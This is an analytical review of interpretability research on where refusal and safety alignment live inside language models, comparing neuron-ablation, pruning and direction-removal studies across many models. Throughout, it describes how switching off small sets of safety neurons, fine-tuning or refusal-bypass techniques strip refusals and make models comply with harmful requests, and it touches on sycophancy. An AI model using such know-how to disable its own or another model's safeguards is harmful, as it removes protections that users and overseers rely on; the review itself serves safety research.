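Another experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that concentration is not the main reason why alignment is fragile. If it were, protecting the important weights should make the model less fragile. They froze the weights that ranked highest for safety and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary examples, which can accidentally erode refusal. The model then complied with 94% of harmful requests when no weights were frozen and 89% when two thirds were. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism.

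Chen and colleagues found a similar proportion by adding safety instead of removing it. They copied the activations of about 5% of neurons from aligned models into unaligned ones, which recovered over 90% of the aligned models' safety score. The later conference version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, also gives the 5% figure. The unaligned models already had some of that score, though. On the main benchmark, the copied activations reproduced all of the improvement from preference training in Llama 2, 97% of it in Mistral and 81% in Gemma. On a second benchmark, HarmBench, they reproduced 71 to 82%.

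Chen and colleagues used the same number of neurons in every model, so their figures don't show whether alignment was most concentrated in the best-aligned model. Later studies have reported even smaller sets of neurons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, put safety neurons at under 1%, and *Who Transfers Safety?* describes a "remarkably small yet critical" group that several languages share.

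### What alignment training makes compact

Testing whether alignment training concentrates anything requires comparing models before and after it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for the weights a model uses to write a harmful answer once its refusal has been bypassed, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. Their 2026 ICLR conference abstract, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, summarises the result as "greater compression" of these weights in aligned models.

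Orgad and colleagues adapted Wei and colleagues' subtraction method to find weights that help produce harmful answers but aren't needed for ordinary tasks, and set those weights to zero. Removing 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) made the answers much less harmful. The pruned models refused or, if they could no longer refuse, often produced gibberish. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size from the same matrices changed almost nothing.

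To compare models, Orgad and colleagues varied the number of weights removed and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness they could get without lowering accuracy on trivia questions by more than five percentage points. A large reduction means the weights for harmful answers are easy to separate from the rest of the model. The table gives the results when they used a standard technique for getting past refusals.

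| Model | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 92.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 18.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 37.1% | 99.1% |

The Qwen base models start high, and Orgad and colleagues think this is because their pre-training text already contained examples of refusal. OLMo 3 is the most informative case because its developer publishes intermediate versions. Its figure reached 82% after fine-tuning on example answers and 98% after direct preference optimisation. Orgad and colleagues then repeated the test with the models' refusal mechanism disabled and allowed a ten-point loss of accuracy. The figure fell to 39% for the version fine-tuned on examples, but only to 94% for the version that had also undergone preference optimisation.

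Successive versions of one model share an architecture, so comparing them gives much better evidence about the effect of training than comparing four unrelated models. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because each later version also had more training in general, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could separate the two. Model size also matters, since among aligned Qwen2.5 models the weights for harmful answers were inseparable from the rest at 1.5 billion parameters and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

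Alignment training therefore seems to make a model's ability to produce harmful answers more compact, rather than the value commitment that holds that ability in check. Removing the weights behind the harmful ability leaves the commitment in place and often makes the model more cautious. When Orgad and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B, its refusal rate in the same test rose from 35% to 59%. A pruned version also declined 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%.

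The weights behind refusal are mostly different from those behind harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues ran similar searches for the weights behind four abilities: producing harmful answers, refusing, detecting harm and explaining why a request is harmful. For any two of these abilities, less than 3.3% of the weights found for either one were found for both. After losing the weights for harmful answers, Llama explained what was wrong with a request almost as well as before, scoring 4.2 out of 5 instead of 4.6. But it became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and called 32% of the harmless ones harmful, up from 2%.

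Detecting harm is probably the closest of the four abilities to a value judgment. In Llama, Orgad and colleagues found no set of weights whose removal stopped the model from detecting harm without also ruining its factual recall and the coherence of its answers. They did find such a set in Qwen2.5 14B.

Refusal looks more compact, since Orgad and colleagues traced it to a few consecutive layers, 11 to 16% of each model. Yet two methods of finding refusal weights in Llama 3.1 8B selected sets that overlapped by only 0.02%, although removing either set weakened refusal. The size of one such set is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model supports refusal. Orgad and colleagues traced refusal only in aligned models, so their results don't show whether it became more compact as alignment progressed.

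### Does the explanation fit the four models?

Hu and colleagues' explanation, that stronger alignment makes a model easier to disturb, fits one of their two pairs of models but not the other. Mistral started with more support than Llama 3 and lost more. Qwen2.5 started with the lowest support of the four models but lost more than InternLM3, which should have had the larger drop if the explanation were right. Hu and colleagues comment only that Qwen2.5 seems to be more influenced by its value neurons, which restates the result.

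Guessing would also achieve one success in two on average. Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence, because a random ranking of four models would match the predicted one about 4% of the time (1 in 24).

Mistral's larger drop also has simpler explanations. It started with a higher score, so it had more points to lose, and the search may have worked better on it. Hu and colleagues interpret its larger number of hits on the diagonal as a sign of successful identification, and switching off more of the right neurons will cause a bigger drop at any level of alignment. They also found that the procedure can change the size of the drop within a single model. In Llama 3, neurons located while the model read a story with a ready-made rationale had larger effects than neurons located while it wrote its own answer. They do not report the effect of switching off random neurons, which would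 have shown how much of Mistral's loss came from general damage.

Hu and colleagues base their explanation on differences between models, but the same data would allow a better test within each model. They could have checked whether the values a model supports most among the twelve, such as dedication, lose more support than those it supports least, such as freedom, when neurons are switched off. This would hold the model's architecture and training constant.

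It is also doubtful that Mistral is the more strongly aligned model beyond this benchmark. Orgad and colleagues tested the same version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and describe it as lacking explicit alignment training. With refusals bypassed, its answers scored 0.70 out of 1 for harmfulness, compared with 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B. Zhao and colleagues report harmfulness scores of 70.8 for an earlier version of Mistral and 65.5 for the Llama 3 model that Hu and colleagues used. These gaps are modest, but they run in the opposite direction to the dilemma scores. Judged by its safety training or by how it handles harmful requests, Mistral is the less aligned of the two, so its larger loss would suggest that weaker alignment is easier to disturb.

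## The view that stronger alignment withstands more

Hu and colleagues' explanation fits a model whose commitment depends on a few neurons. Thorough alignment training may instead give a model several overlapping ways of reaching the same refusal. The training examples cover many kinds of harm in many wordings, and one small group of neurons is unlikely to detect them all. If longer training involves more groups and their functions overlap, switching off one group will have little effect on a strongly aligned model, because other groups can still produce the refusal. A different behaviour could also serve as a backup. A model that can no longer produce "I can't help with that" may still warn that the request is illegal and give no further answer.

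### Several ways to refuse in one model

One model can contain several largely different sets of units that each produce refusals. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) took Llama 3 8B during its safety training, froze its weights, and gave every unit in the feed-forward layers a trainable on/off switch. (Their units are rows of the weight matrices, not whole neurons.) They trained the switches to find a small set of units that would produce refusals with all other feed-forward units off, and without which the model would comply. When they ran separate searches at the same stage of training, an average of 26% of the units in either of two sets were in both. For two random sets, each containing 1% of the units, that figure would be about 0.5%.

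Yu and colleagues take the low overlap as evidence of redundancy, but the search may have made the sets look more capable than they are. The search scored each set on how well it produced refusals to harmful requests, with no penalty for refusals to harmless ones, so a set could score well by making the model refuse everything.

They also ablated such sets in three base models, which refuse some harmful requests even without safety training. On the HarmBench benchmark, removing one set cut refusals to under 1% and raised compliance from 33–48% to about 90%. Removing the same number of random units raised compliance much less. This is consistent with a weak commitment that has no backups, but the search required the model to comply once the set was removed, so the set would have included any backups. Researchers would need to repeat the ablation at successive stages of alignment training to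 find out whether backups accumulate.

### Backup neurons in ten models

Li and colleagues looked for backups more directly with their repeated searches. They found between 48 and 130 safety neurons in each of ten models, which have 2 to 32 billion parameters and take both text and images. Switching off all the safety neurons found in a model lowered its refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same datasets as the search, and by 2 to 21 points on 200 questions from another dataset, Do-Not-Answer. This hardly affected the models' other abilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models with completed runs, and prediction error rose by no more than 7.4% in any model.

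In a larger comparison, each model received 472 harmful requests, once without a picture and once with each of seven kinds of picture, from a blank square to a harmful scene. The table averages GPT-4o's judgments over these eight conditions. The retained shares and rank correlations in this section were calculated for this report from published figures.

| Model | Neurons ablated | Share found after the first round | Refusals before | Refusals after | Retained share |
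|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 22% | 72.5% | 7.5% | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 28% | 84.8% | 12.8% | 0.15 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 27% | 88.3% | 45.2% | 0.51 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 44% | 89.3% | 40.4% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 29% | 93.0% | 6.0% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 32% | 97.0% | 70.0% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 62% | 97.9% | 57.9% | 0.59 |
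| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 40% | 98.3% | 87.2% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 33% | 98.3% | 90.3% | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 123 | 48% | 98.4% | 71.7% | 0.73 |

Many neurons showed an effect only after others were switched off. In Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, a version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before it answers, the first round confirmed 50 neurons, the second 55 and the third 25. In GLM-4.1V, which refused least often, the rounds confirmed 40, 1 and 10. Across the ten models, the share of neurons found after the first round rises with the initial refusal rate, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.8, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. This is the most direct sign in these studies that stronger alignment comes with more backups.

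Some of the neurons found in later rounds may not be backups, though. Li and colleagues tested only the 500 top-scoring candidates out of about 2,000 in each round, so a neuron could be found late simply because it hadn't ranked in the top 500 before. The neurons found late also can't explain why a model kept refusing after the final ablation, because that ablation removed them too, so something the search had not found must have kept Qwen3.5-9B refusing.

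### Do the models that refuse most lose least?

In the table, the models that refused most often before ablation generally kept the largest share of their refusals (rank correlation about 0.8). The correlation is similar within the six Qwen models (0.9) and among the other four (0.8), so it doesn't come only from a difference between developers. Models with higher initial refusal rates in the table also tended to lose fewer points on the two text-only tests, the held-out requests and Do-Not-Answer (rank correlation about −0.7 for each).

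Switching off about fifty neurons in each of Qwen3-VL-2B and GLM-4.1V eliminated nearly all their refusals, while Qwen3.5-9B still refused 90% of the requests after losing 100 neurons. The sturdier models therefore did not keep refusing because the search had removed fewer of their neurons.

Ten models are a small sample, however, and six of them come from one developer. Half of the models had refusal rates between 97.0% and 98.4% before ablation, so close to 100% that the measure barely separates them, yet the share of refusals they retained ranges from 0.59 to 0.92. Qwen3.5-9B and its thinking variant differed by less than half a point before ablation, but the first retained 0.92 of its refusals and the second 0.59. Qwen3-VL-2B is the clearest exception to the pattern, because it refused more often than either InternVL model before ablation and then lost almost all of its refusals.

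The starting scores are high partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the requests. They wanted to study models that were actively refusing, so they kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models had refused as plain text. The initial refusal rate therefore mostly reflects how often a model complied when nearly all the others refused. It provides little information about borderline requests, on which models differ more.

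The pattern also disappears in another of their tests on the same ten models, which paired a harmful picture with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity it showed. Initial refusal rates varied much more, from 10% to 93%, which should make any relationship easier to see. After the same neurons were ablated, the rank correlation between the initial refusal rate and the share of refusals retained was about −0.1, or 0.2 without GLM-4.1V, which had hardly any refusals to lose. Qwen3.5-9B, the most robust model on direct requests, also had the highest initial refusal rate here but retained only 0.65 of its refusals.

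Other models show little sign of the pattern. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) tested eight text-only Llama and Qwen2.5 models in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*. Across these models, the rank correlation between initial refusals and the share of refusals retained is only about 0.2.

### A weaker commitment that is harder to find

Li and colleagues' experiments with pictures allow a comparison within each model. All ten models refused less often when the harm was in the picture than when the user directly asked for something harmful, so refusing when the harm is in a picture is the weaker commitment. If weaker commitments had fewer backups, this one should have been easier to switch off. But the search for neurons that respond to harmful pictures confirmed at most nine in any model, and the effect of ablating them on refusals in the neutral-instruction test ranged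 from a 7-point drop to a 24-point rise. Ablating the text safety neurons lowered refusals in the same test more consistently, by 20 points on average.

Li and colleagues conclude that visual safety is too diffuse to trace to a few neurons. They also removed the directions in the hidden state at a single layer that best separated harmful inputs from harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five directions for pictures lowered refusals, as identified by stock phrases, by 33 points, and removing fifty lowered them by 53. Removing fifty random directions lowered them by 25 points, so roughly half of the larger drop was specific to the chosen directions. For text, removing five directions lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing a hundred lowered them by 7.

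They interpret the early levelling-off for text as a sign that text safety occupies about five directions, while visual safety needs at least fifty. But the loss levelled off at only 5 points, in a model that lost 72 when they ablated its 105 text safety neurons. Refusal of harmful text may instead depend little on these directions at that layer. Results from other models don't consistently support the idea that weaker alignment is more fragile, because fragility also depends on what is removed. GLM-4.1V lost 48 points after the removal of five text directions, but Qwen3-VL-2B, which neuron ablation had affected even more, lost only 7.

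### What remains when the refusal phrases go

A model can stop giving stock refusals like "I'm unable to assist" and still not help. Liu and colleagues ablated fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B and sorted its 520 answers to harmful requests into stock refusals, warnings that gave no help, unclear cases and compliance. Only three answers complied. The largest group, 296 answers, changed from a stock refusal to a warning. Asked how to break into a computer, for example, the intact model declined to assist and added that hacking is illegal. The ablated model left out the refusal to assist, called hacking "illegal and unethical" and described the legal consequences.

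Another 96 answers became unclear. These groups and the three answers that complied add up to 76% of the answers, slightly less than the 80% that Liu and colleagues report as changed. Liu and colleagues rightly find the unclear answers more worrying than the warnings. Some of the unclear answers began as the article or story the user had asked for before changing course. Counting only the three compliant answers therefore understates what went wrong, by an amount that depends on how one judges the 96 unclear ones.

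A smaller test in the same paper seems to contradict this result. The intact model refused 14 of the 16 harmful requests, and Liu and colleagues report that ablating fifty neurons turned 12 of those 14 refusals (86%) into compliance, compared with 0.6% in the larger test.

Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring. The smaller test scored answers only as refusal or compliance, using at most the first 60 tokens of each. An answer that opens by calling hacking illegal contains no phrase such as "I can't", so it could easily be scored as compliance. If the larger test had counted every warning and unclear answer as compliance, its compliance rate would have been 76%, equivalent to 10 or 11 answers out of 14, which nearly matches the smaller test's result. The smaller test also used the same requests that Liu and colleagues had used to find the neurons, which may have made the effect a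 little larger.

Liu and colleagues describe safety in this model as three layers. The first, stock refusals, depends on the fifty neurons. Beneath it are warnings about harm, which continued after they removed 500 neurons, and then factual arguments against the request, which persisted through every ablation they tried. The deeper layers are less certain than the first. When they removed 1,000 neurons in the smaller test, all 14 answers counted as compliance and the refusal margin turned negative. Answers in that test were scored only as compliance or refusal, so it is unclear whether the warnings also disappeared.

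If the layers exist, they explain how a model can lose most of its refusal margin and still not help. But they don't show that stronger alignment training helps a model withstand more ablation. Liu and colleagues attribute the warnings to pre-training, and their comparison of two versions of Qwen2.5-7B is consistent with that. The base model already had a refusal margin of about 4 on harmful requests, compared with about 16 for the aligned version. If what survives ablation was there before alignment, a lightly aligned model could have it too.

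When Liu and colleagues repeated the search using only requests about suicide, about two thirds of the top fifty neurons were the same as before, but the most important neuron for refusals in general was not even in the top 500. Switching off the general neurons made 7 of 17 answers about suicide firmer, changing "I am unable to" to "I cannot". A model can evidently have partly separate neurons for different kinds of harm, as one would expect if broad alignment training uses several groups of neurons.

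### Counting phrases can reverse the answer

Li and colleagues' results on ten models show how much the answer to the central question depends on whether refusal is measured by a model's wording or its decision. Their GPT-4o judge counts an answer as a refusal if it gives only warnings or a harmless generic reply, so it would have scored most of Qwen3-4B's changed answers as refusals, while their list of stock phrases would have missed many of them.

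On the 472 harmful requests without pictures, the ratio of the drop in refusals as judged by GPT-4o to the drop in stock refusal phrases is lowest in Qwen3.5-9B (0.09) and highest in GLM-4.1V (1.88). Qwen3.5-9B therefore lost its usual phrases much more often than it stopped refusing. GLM-4.1V lost more refusals than phrases, either because some answers helped while keeping a phrase such as "I'm sorry", or because before ablation it had often refused in words that were not on the list. Eight of the ten models have ratios of at least 0.37, so in most of them ablation affected the decision to refuse to some extent.

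The ratio also depends on the questions. For Gemma 4 it is 0.97 on the 472 requests but 0.09 on Do-Not-Answer, where ablation removed stock phrases from 23.5% of the answers and removed only 2% of the refusals. The ratio is therefore not a fixed property of a model, and neurons that control only wording on one dataset may control more than wording on another.

On Do-Not-Answer, the relationship between alignment strength and lost refusals depends on how refusals are scored. When GPT-4o judges the responses, models with higher initial refusal rates tended to lose fewer refusals, with the rank correlation of −0.7 already mentioned. When refusals are identified by stock phrases, the correlation is about +0.4, so the stronger models tended to lose slightly more. For example, Qwen3.5-9B lost 30.5 points by phrases and 7.5 by judgment, while GLM-4.1V lost 17 and 8. With only ten models, a correlation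 of 0.4 could easily be due to chance, but the phrase counts alone provide no support for the view that stronger alignment withstands more, and perhaps some for the opposite view.

### Languages with more safety neurons

Comparing languages within one model avoids differences in architecture, and a model can be much better aligned in one language than in another. In an extreme case from *Who Transfers Safety?*, which studied Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in seven languages, Llama complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests in English but more than 65% in Bengali.

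The paper looks for safety neurons separately in each language, defining a neuron as a row or column of the attention weights rather than a feed-forward unit. In each layer, it ranks neurons by how much the model's output changes when they are switched off, takes the top 3% for harmful requests, and removes those that are also in the top 3% for ordinary requests. Both models were safer in languages with more of the remaining neurons. The paper calls this relationship monotonic but gives no correlation coefficient, on the grounds that the relationship isn't linear, although a rank correlation doesn't require linearity.

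Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, report correlation coefficients across ten languages in Qwen3-VL-8B. The correlation between the number of safety neurons and the rate of unsafe answers was −0.81 when the harm was mainly in the picture and −0.70 when it was mainly in the text. English and Chinese had more safety neurons than the other languages, mostly in the middle-to-late layers. These neurons are feed-forward units, which they ranked by average activation multiplied by the length of the output vector. They too took the top 3% for harmful inputs and removed any that were also in the top 3% for harmless ones.

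These findings are evidence against the idea that better alignment concentrates a commitment in fewer neurons. Li and colleagues' models show a similar but less clear pattern. Models with higher initial refusal rates tended to have more safety neurons, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

However, the counts in the multilingual studies may not measure how much safety machinery a model has for each language. The lists of neurons for harmful and for ordinary inputs have a fixed length, so the number left after subtraction depends only on how much the lists overlap. If each list has 300 neurons and they share 280, 20 safety neurons remain, and if they share 295, 5 remain. A model that understands Bengali poorly would probably process harmful and harmless Bengali requests in much the same way, and would also fail to notice the harm. Poor comprehension could therefore cause both the low count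 and the unsafe answers, even with no difference in backups between languages.

Switching off safety neurons does show that they matter. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Shi and colleagues found that it raised the rate of unsafe answers from 31% to 51% for harmful pictures and from 20% to 58% for harmful text. Switching off random neurons instead gave rates of 26% and 21%. The model's scores on multilingual mathematics problems were the same whether they switched off safety neurons or random ones.

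*Who Transfers Safety?* reports similar effects for the attention units and suggests that safety in the less safe languages depends on neurons shared with English. Switching off only the shared neurons raised compliance in those languages by 9 to 12 points in Qwen3-8B and by about 6 in Llama. Switching off all the safety neurons raised it by 26 to 33 points in Qwen and 36 to 37 in Llama, averaged over a set of languages that also included English, though the paper describes the two effects as comparable. The shared neurons evidently contribute to safety, but each language's other safety neurons seem to contribute more.

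If safer answers count as stronger alignment, the two papers' ablation results conflict. Qwen3-8B resisted 84% of harmful requests on one test set and retained 0.69 of that resistance without its safety neurons, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted 70% and retained 0.47. The stronger model also retained more on the second test set. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B gave safe answers to 80% of requests with harmful text and 69% of those with harmful pictures. After ablation, it retained 0.52 of its safe answers for text and 0.70 for pictures, so it lost a larger share on the type of request it had originally answered more safely.

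## The view that architecture decides, not the strength of alignment

The strength of a model's alignment leaves much of its sensitivity unexplained. In Li and colleagues' tests, for example, Qwen3.5-9B withstood ablation much better than its thinking variant, although the two had refused almost equally often beforehand. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed that sensitivity depends instead on the route a behaviour takes through the network. Removing a few neurons near the output will remove much of the refusal if those neurons supply much of the push towards it, however thorough the alignment training was, but will change little if the residual stream already carries the decision when it reaches them.

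### A ratio read at the last layer

Liu and colleagues compared 13 models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and SmolLM). They ablated the fifty neurons with the highest signed importance and measured how much of the refusal margin disappeared. To predict the loss without ablating anything, they calculated a ratio:

FFN/Skip = |d · f| / |d · h|

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the last layer, f is the vector that the last layer's feed-forward block adds to it, and d is the direction that raises the refusal margin. "Skip" refers to the connection that carries the stream past each block unchanged. If the incoming stream contributes 10 points to the margin and the feed-forward block adds 5.7, the ratio is 0.57, the value for Qwen3-4B.

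Liu and colleagues report that the ratio explains 81% of the variance in how much ablation weakens refusal. Qwen3-4B lost 61% of its refusal margin, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B each lost 39%, and Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 4 lost none. They think Qwen routes refusal through a small group of feed-forward neurons, Llama spreads it along the residual stream, and Gemma's design protects it.

Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks that published a summary of the work, suggests using the ratio as a "safety fragility score". Security teams could then compare models without attacking them. The company sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in such a score. The score is useful only if the ratio also predicts sensitivity in models that weren't used to find the pattern.

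### Eight behaviours in one model

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested eight behaviours in one model, Qwen3-4B. Only two, refusal and sycophancy, depended on the neurons located for them. Ablation cut the refusal margin by 64% on the prompts used for the search, and it cut the corresponding margin for sycophancy by 80%. The sycophancy margin measures whether the model says "No" rather than "Yes" to a user's false claim.

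The six unaffected behaviours were choosing between English and Chinese, recalling facts, starting to reason step by step, recognising arithmetic, calling a tool and writing code. Larger ablations made little difference. Removing 200 language neurons never made the model answer an English prompt in Chinese, and removing 200 neurons for factual recall made it lose at most one of 16 correct answers.

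Liu and colleagues were able to change the language of the model's answers by adding a direction pointing from English words towards Chinese words to the residual stream at a middle layer. The model then answered 99.1% of 580 English prompts in Chinese. The choice of language is therefore easy to change, but not through the neurons that respond to it most. This is good evidence that one model can produce different behaviours through different mechanisms. The same intervention failed for arithmetic, code, facts and step-by-step reasoning, so where in the model those are determined remains unknown.

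Since all eight behaviours share one architecture, architecture alone can't explain why some are sensitive and others aren't. The experiment supports the claim that routing matters, but it doesn't show whether a model's design or its training determines the route. It is also a weak test of the ratio, because Liu and colleagues report a value for only three of the eight behaviours: 0.57 for refusal, 0.57 for sycophancy and 0.20 for language. The 80% figure is uncertain because another table in the paper gives the same loss for the same model after ablating 200 neurons, not fifty.

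### Why training against a habit might create a bottleneck

Liu and colleagues think refusal and sycophancy stand out because alignment training had to oppose tendencies from pre-training. A model that has learned to continue text will tend to go along with a request or agree with a claim, and the residual stream carries that tendency to the output. Alignment training counters it through a small number of neurons, so the tendency returns when those neurons are switched off. Answering English in English needs no such correction because the model already learned to do it in pre-training.

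This account fits the results, but two positive cases out of eight are limited evidence, and the classification is inconsistent. The paper's table lists tool use as a behaviour that training did not oppose, while the text says that training did oppose it but that attention handles it. If the text is right, opposition isn't enough to make a behaviour depend on neurons, and predicting the result would require already knowing whether neurons or attention handle the behaviour. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B also fits the account poorly, because it already had a positive refusal margin on harmful requests. Alignment training therefore strengthened an existing tendency to refuse instead of reversing a tendency to comply.

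To investigate the mechanism, Liu and colleagues compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after alignment training. All the changes above their size threshold were in the attention weights, and none were in the fifty neurons they had located. They infer that training changed attention so that it sends refusal signals through existing neurons.

The weight transplants in *Localizing Safety Alignment* suggest that training puts at least some of what matters into the feed-forward weights, not all of it into attention. A Qwen-based model that had answered 30 harmful requests from one benchmark refused 27 of them after receiving the feed-forward weights of its safety-trained counterpart, and 10 after receiving the attention weights. In a Llama pair, the figures were 17 and zero.

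The result shows a weakness in Liu and colleagues' comparison, because counting only the largest changes would miss many small changes in the feed-forward weights that together matter. It doesn't directly refute the account of Qwen2.5-7B, since these were different models with different safety training, and feed-forward blocks contain far more weights than attention does.

### What the 81% rests on

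The ratio that explains 81% of the variance differs slightly from the one in the formula. Liu and colleagues say in their discussion that it counts the last layer's total contribution, including signals that attention passes on from earlier neurons. A version limited to the feed-forward block explained 52%. The 81% figure is therefore less informative about feed-forward neurons than the name "FFN/Skip" suggests.

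The fit also looks much weaker in the six models for which the paper's tables give both the ratio and the drop in refusal margin after ablating fifty neurons.

| Model | Ratio | Loss of refusal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | 58% |

These figures imply that the ratio explains only about 11% of the variance, or 12% for the neurons that integrated gradients selected. The two Qwen2.5 models are the clearest example, since their ratios differ by a factor of more than four but their losses differ by only one percentage point. Six models are too few to establish that the ratio fails to predict losses. But the high figure for all 13 models probably depends heavily on those that lost nothing, such as Gemma 2. A few such points can produce a strong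 correlation even if the ratio explains little of the variation among the other models.

The paper's ratio for a single model also varies between tables. Qwen2.5-7B has 1.06 in two tables and 6.10 in another, and Qwen3.5-4B has 0.32 in one and 0.14 in another. The text describes Llama 3.2 3B's 0.62 as the highest refusal ratio of any model tested, but both figures for Qwen2.5-7B are higher. Some of these tables may use different prompts or behaviours, but a score for comparing models needs a fixed procedure.

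Liu and colleagues also propose cut-offs, which they acknowledge choosing after seeing the results. Above 0.3, a behaviour should depend on neurons that ablation can remove, and below 0.2, on attention. Gemma 3 4B, at 0.20, should have been nearly immune to ablation, but it lost as much of its margin as Llama 3.2 3B did at 0.62.

Some of the correlation may also come from how the two quantities were measured. The ratio compares the last layer's contribution to the refusal margin with the margin already built up in the residual stream. The outcome is how much the same margin falls after neurons are removed, and in Qwen3-4B nearly all of those neurons are in the last fifth of the network. If a model's late layers supply more of the margin, the margin can fall further when late neurons are removed, whether or not the model's refusals change.

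Late ablations also leave the model little chance of self-repair. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed directions that represent particular concepts from the residual streams of three models. When a concept had several possible removal sites, removing it at the deepest one had the largest effect on the final layer in 40 of 42 cases. According to the paper, this is expected from depth alone, since fewer layers remain to rebuild the concept.

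A measurement at the last layer can also miss where refusal starts. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, traced refusal through the attention heads of three models and found a likely trigger about halfway through Qwen3-8B. This head contributed less than 1% of the refusal signal measured at the output, but switching it off partly suppressed the contributions of five of the six later heads tested. In the weight transplants, the feed-forward weights of layers 8 to 11 restored refusal best, while replacing the last five layers of the Llama model did not restore it at all. *Tripwire* (2026) found that safety neurons were most common in the middle of two Llama models and became rarer towards their final layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, they were most common somewhat later than the middle.

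Another part of the data gives the ratio some support. For five Qwen models, Liu and colleagues report the ratio, how strongly the intact model resists false claims, and how much of that resistance disappears after ablating 200 neurons. The rank correlation with the loss is about 0.8 for the ratio and 0.4 for the intact model's resistance. Routing predicted sensitivity better than alignment strength did in this comparison, but five models are too few to settle the question.

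### Design or training?

Even if routing determines sensitivity, a model's architecture does not necessarily determine its route. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences among Qwen models mainly to the method of alignment training, because the ratio varied between generations and did not rise or fall steadily with size. That explanation is also incomplete, because Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B belong to the same generation but have the highest and lowest ratios of the five.

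Models with similar designs can also route refusal differently. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) studied six models in which some attention heads detect harm and later ones promote refusal. On harmful requests, it replaced the detecting heads' output with their output on neutral requests. This removed 30.3% of the extra signal in the refusal heads in Llama 2, but only 0.7% in Llama 3. Both models come from one developer and have broadly similar architectures, so training is a plausible reason for the gap. But their pre-training data and vocabulary also differ, and the comparison can't separate these influences.

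Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model's family is a poor guide to its sensitivity. The six Qwen models they tested span the full range of retained shares found across all ten models. Even within the same generation, Qwen3-VL-2B retained 0.06 and Qwen3-VL-8B retained 0.89.

Size doesn't explain the number of safety neurons either. Li and colleagues found 48 in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, 92 in the 8-billion version and 73 in the 32-billion version. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between size and the number of safety neurons is only about 0.1. They conclude that alignment strategy, rather than the number of parameters, shapes how localised refusal is. Their evidence supports the claim about size better than the claim about alignment strategy, because they did not vary the strategy while holding the model fixed. The cap on candidates in each round of the search could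 also have hidden higher counts in the larger models.

Larger models tend to retain a somewhat larger share of their refusals, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. The share retained correlates more strongly with the initial refusal rate, at 0.8, so in these models alignment strength predicts retention better than size does.

### What shields refusal in Gemma

Gemma is the clearest evidence that architecture matters. Most transformers normalise the residual stream, bringing its values to a standard scale, before each block reads it. Gemma models also normalise each block's output before adding it back. Liu and colleagues found that removing neurons from Gemma 2 had no effect on refusal at any number they tried, and they suggest that this second normalisation is the reason.

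This is hard to accept as a complete explanation, because ablating 200 neurons in the same model, Gemma 2 9B, cut its sycophancy margin on false claims by 58%, although those neurons' output passed through the same normalisation. Liu and colleagues also suggest that earlier neurons in Gemma 2 carry a refusal signal, which attention cancels before the output. That could explain why the two behaviours differ, but it would mean that attention, rather than normalisation, shields refusal from ablation.

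Gemma 2 also caps its final scores, which could make the refusal margin less responsive. It passes each raw score o through the function 30 × tanh(o/30), which flattens out as the result approaches 30. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which studied tasks with two possible answers, typical raw scores were about 42, where a one-point increase in the raw score raises the final score by only about 0.2. However, the cap compresses the margin both before and after ablation, so much of a percentage loss should still be visible. The cap also applies equally to the sycophancy margin, which fell by more than half.

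If Gemma 2 used attention in place of feed-forward neurons, ablating attention heads should weaken its refusals. Frank tried this in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, and refusals fell only from 30 out of 30 to 29. But the result can depend heavily on which heads are removed. In Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, removing five heads in one layer left 30 of 33 refusals, while removing ten heads spread across several layers left 8. A behaviour may therefore survive an ablation because the researchers removed the wrong components rather than because it is robust.

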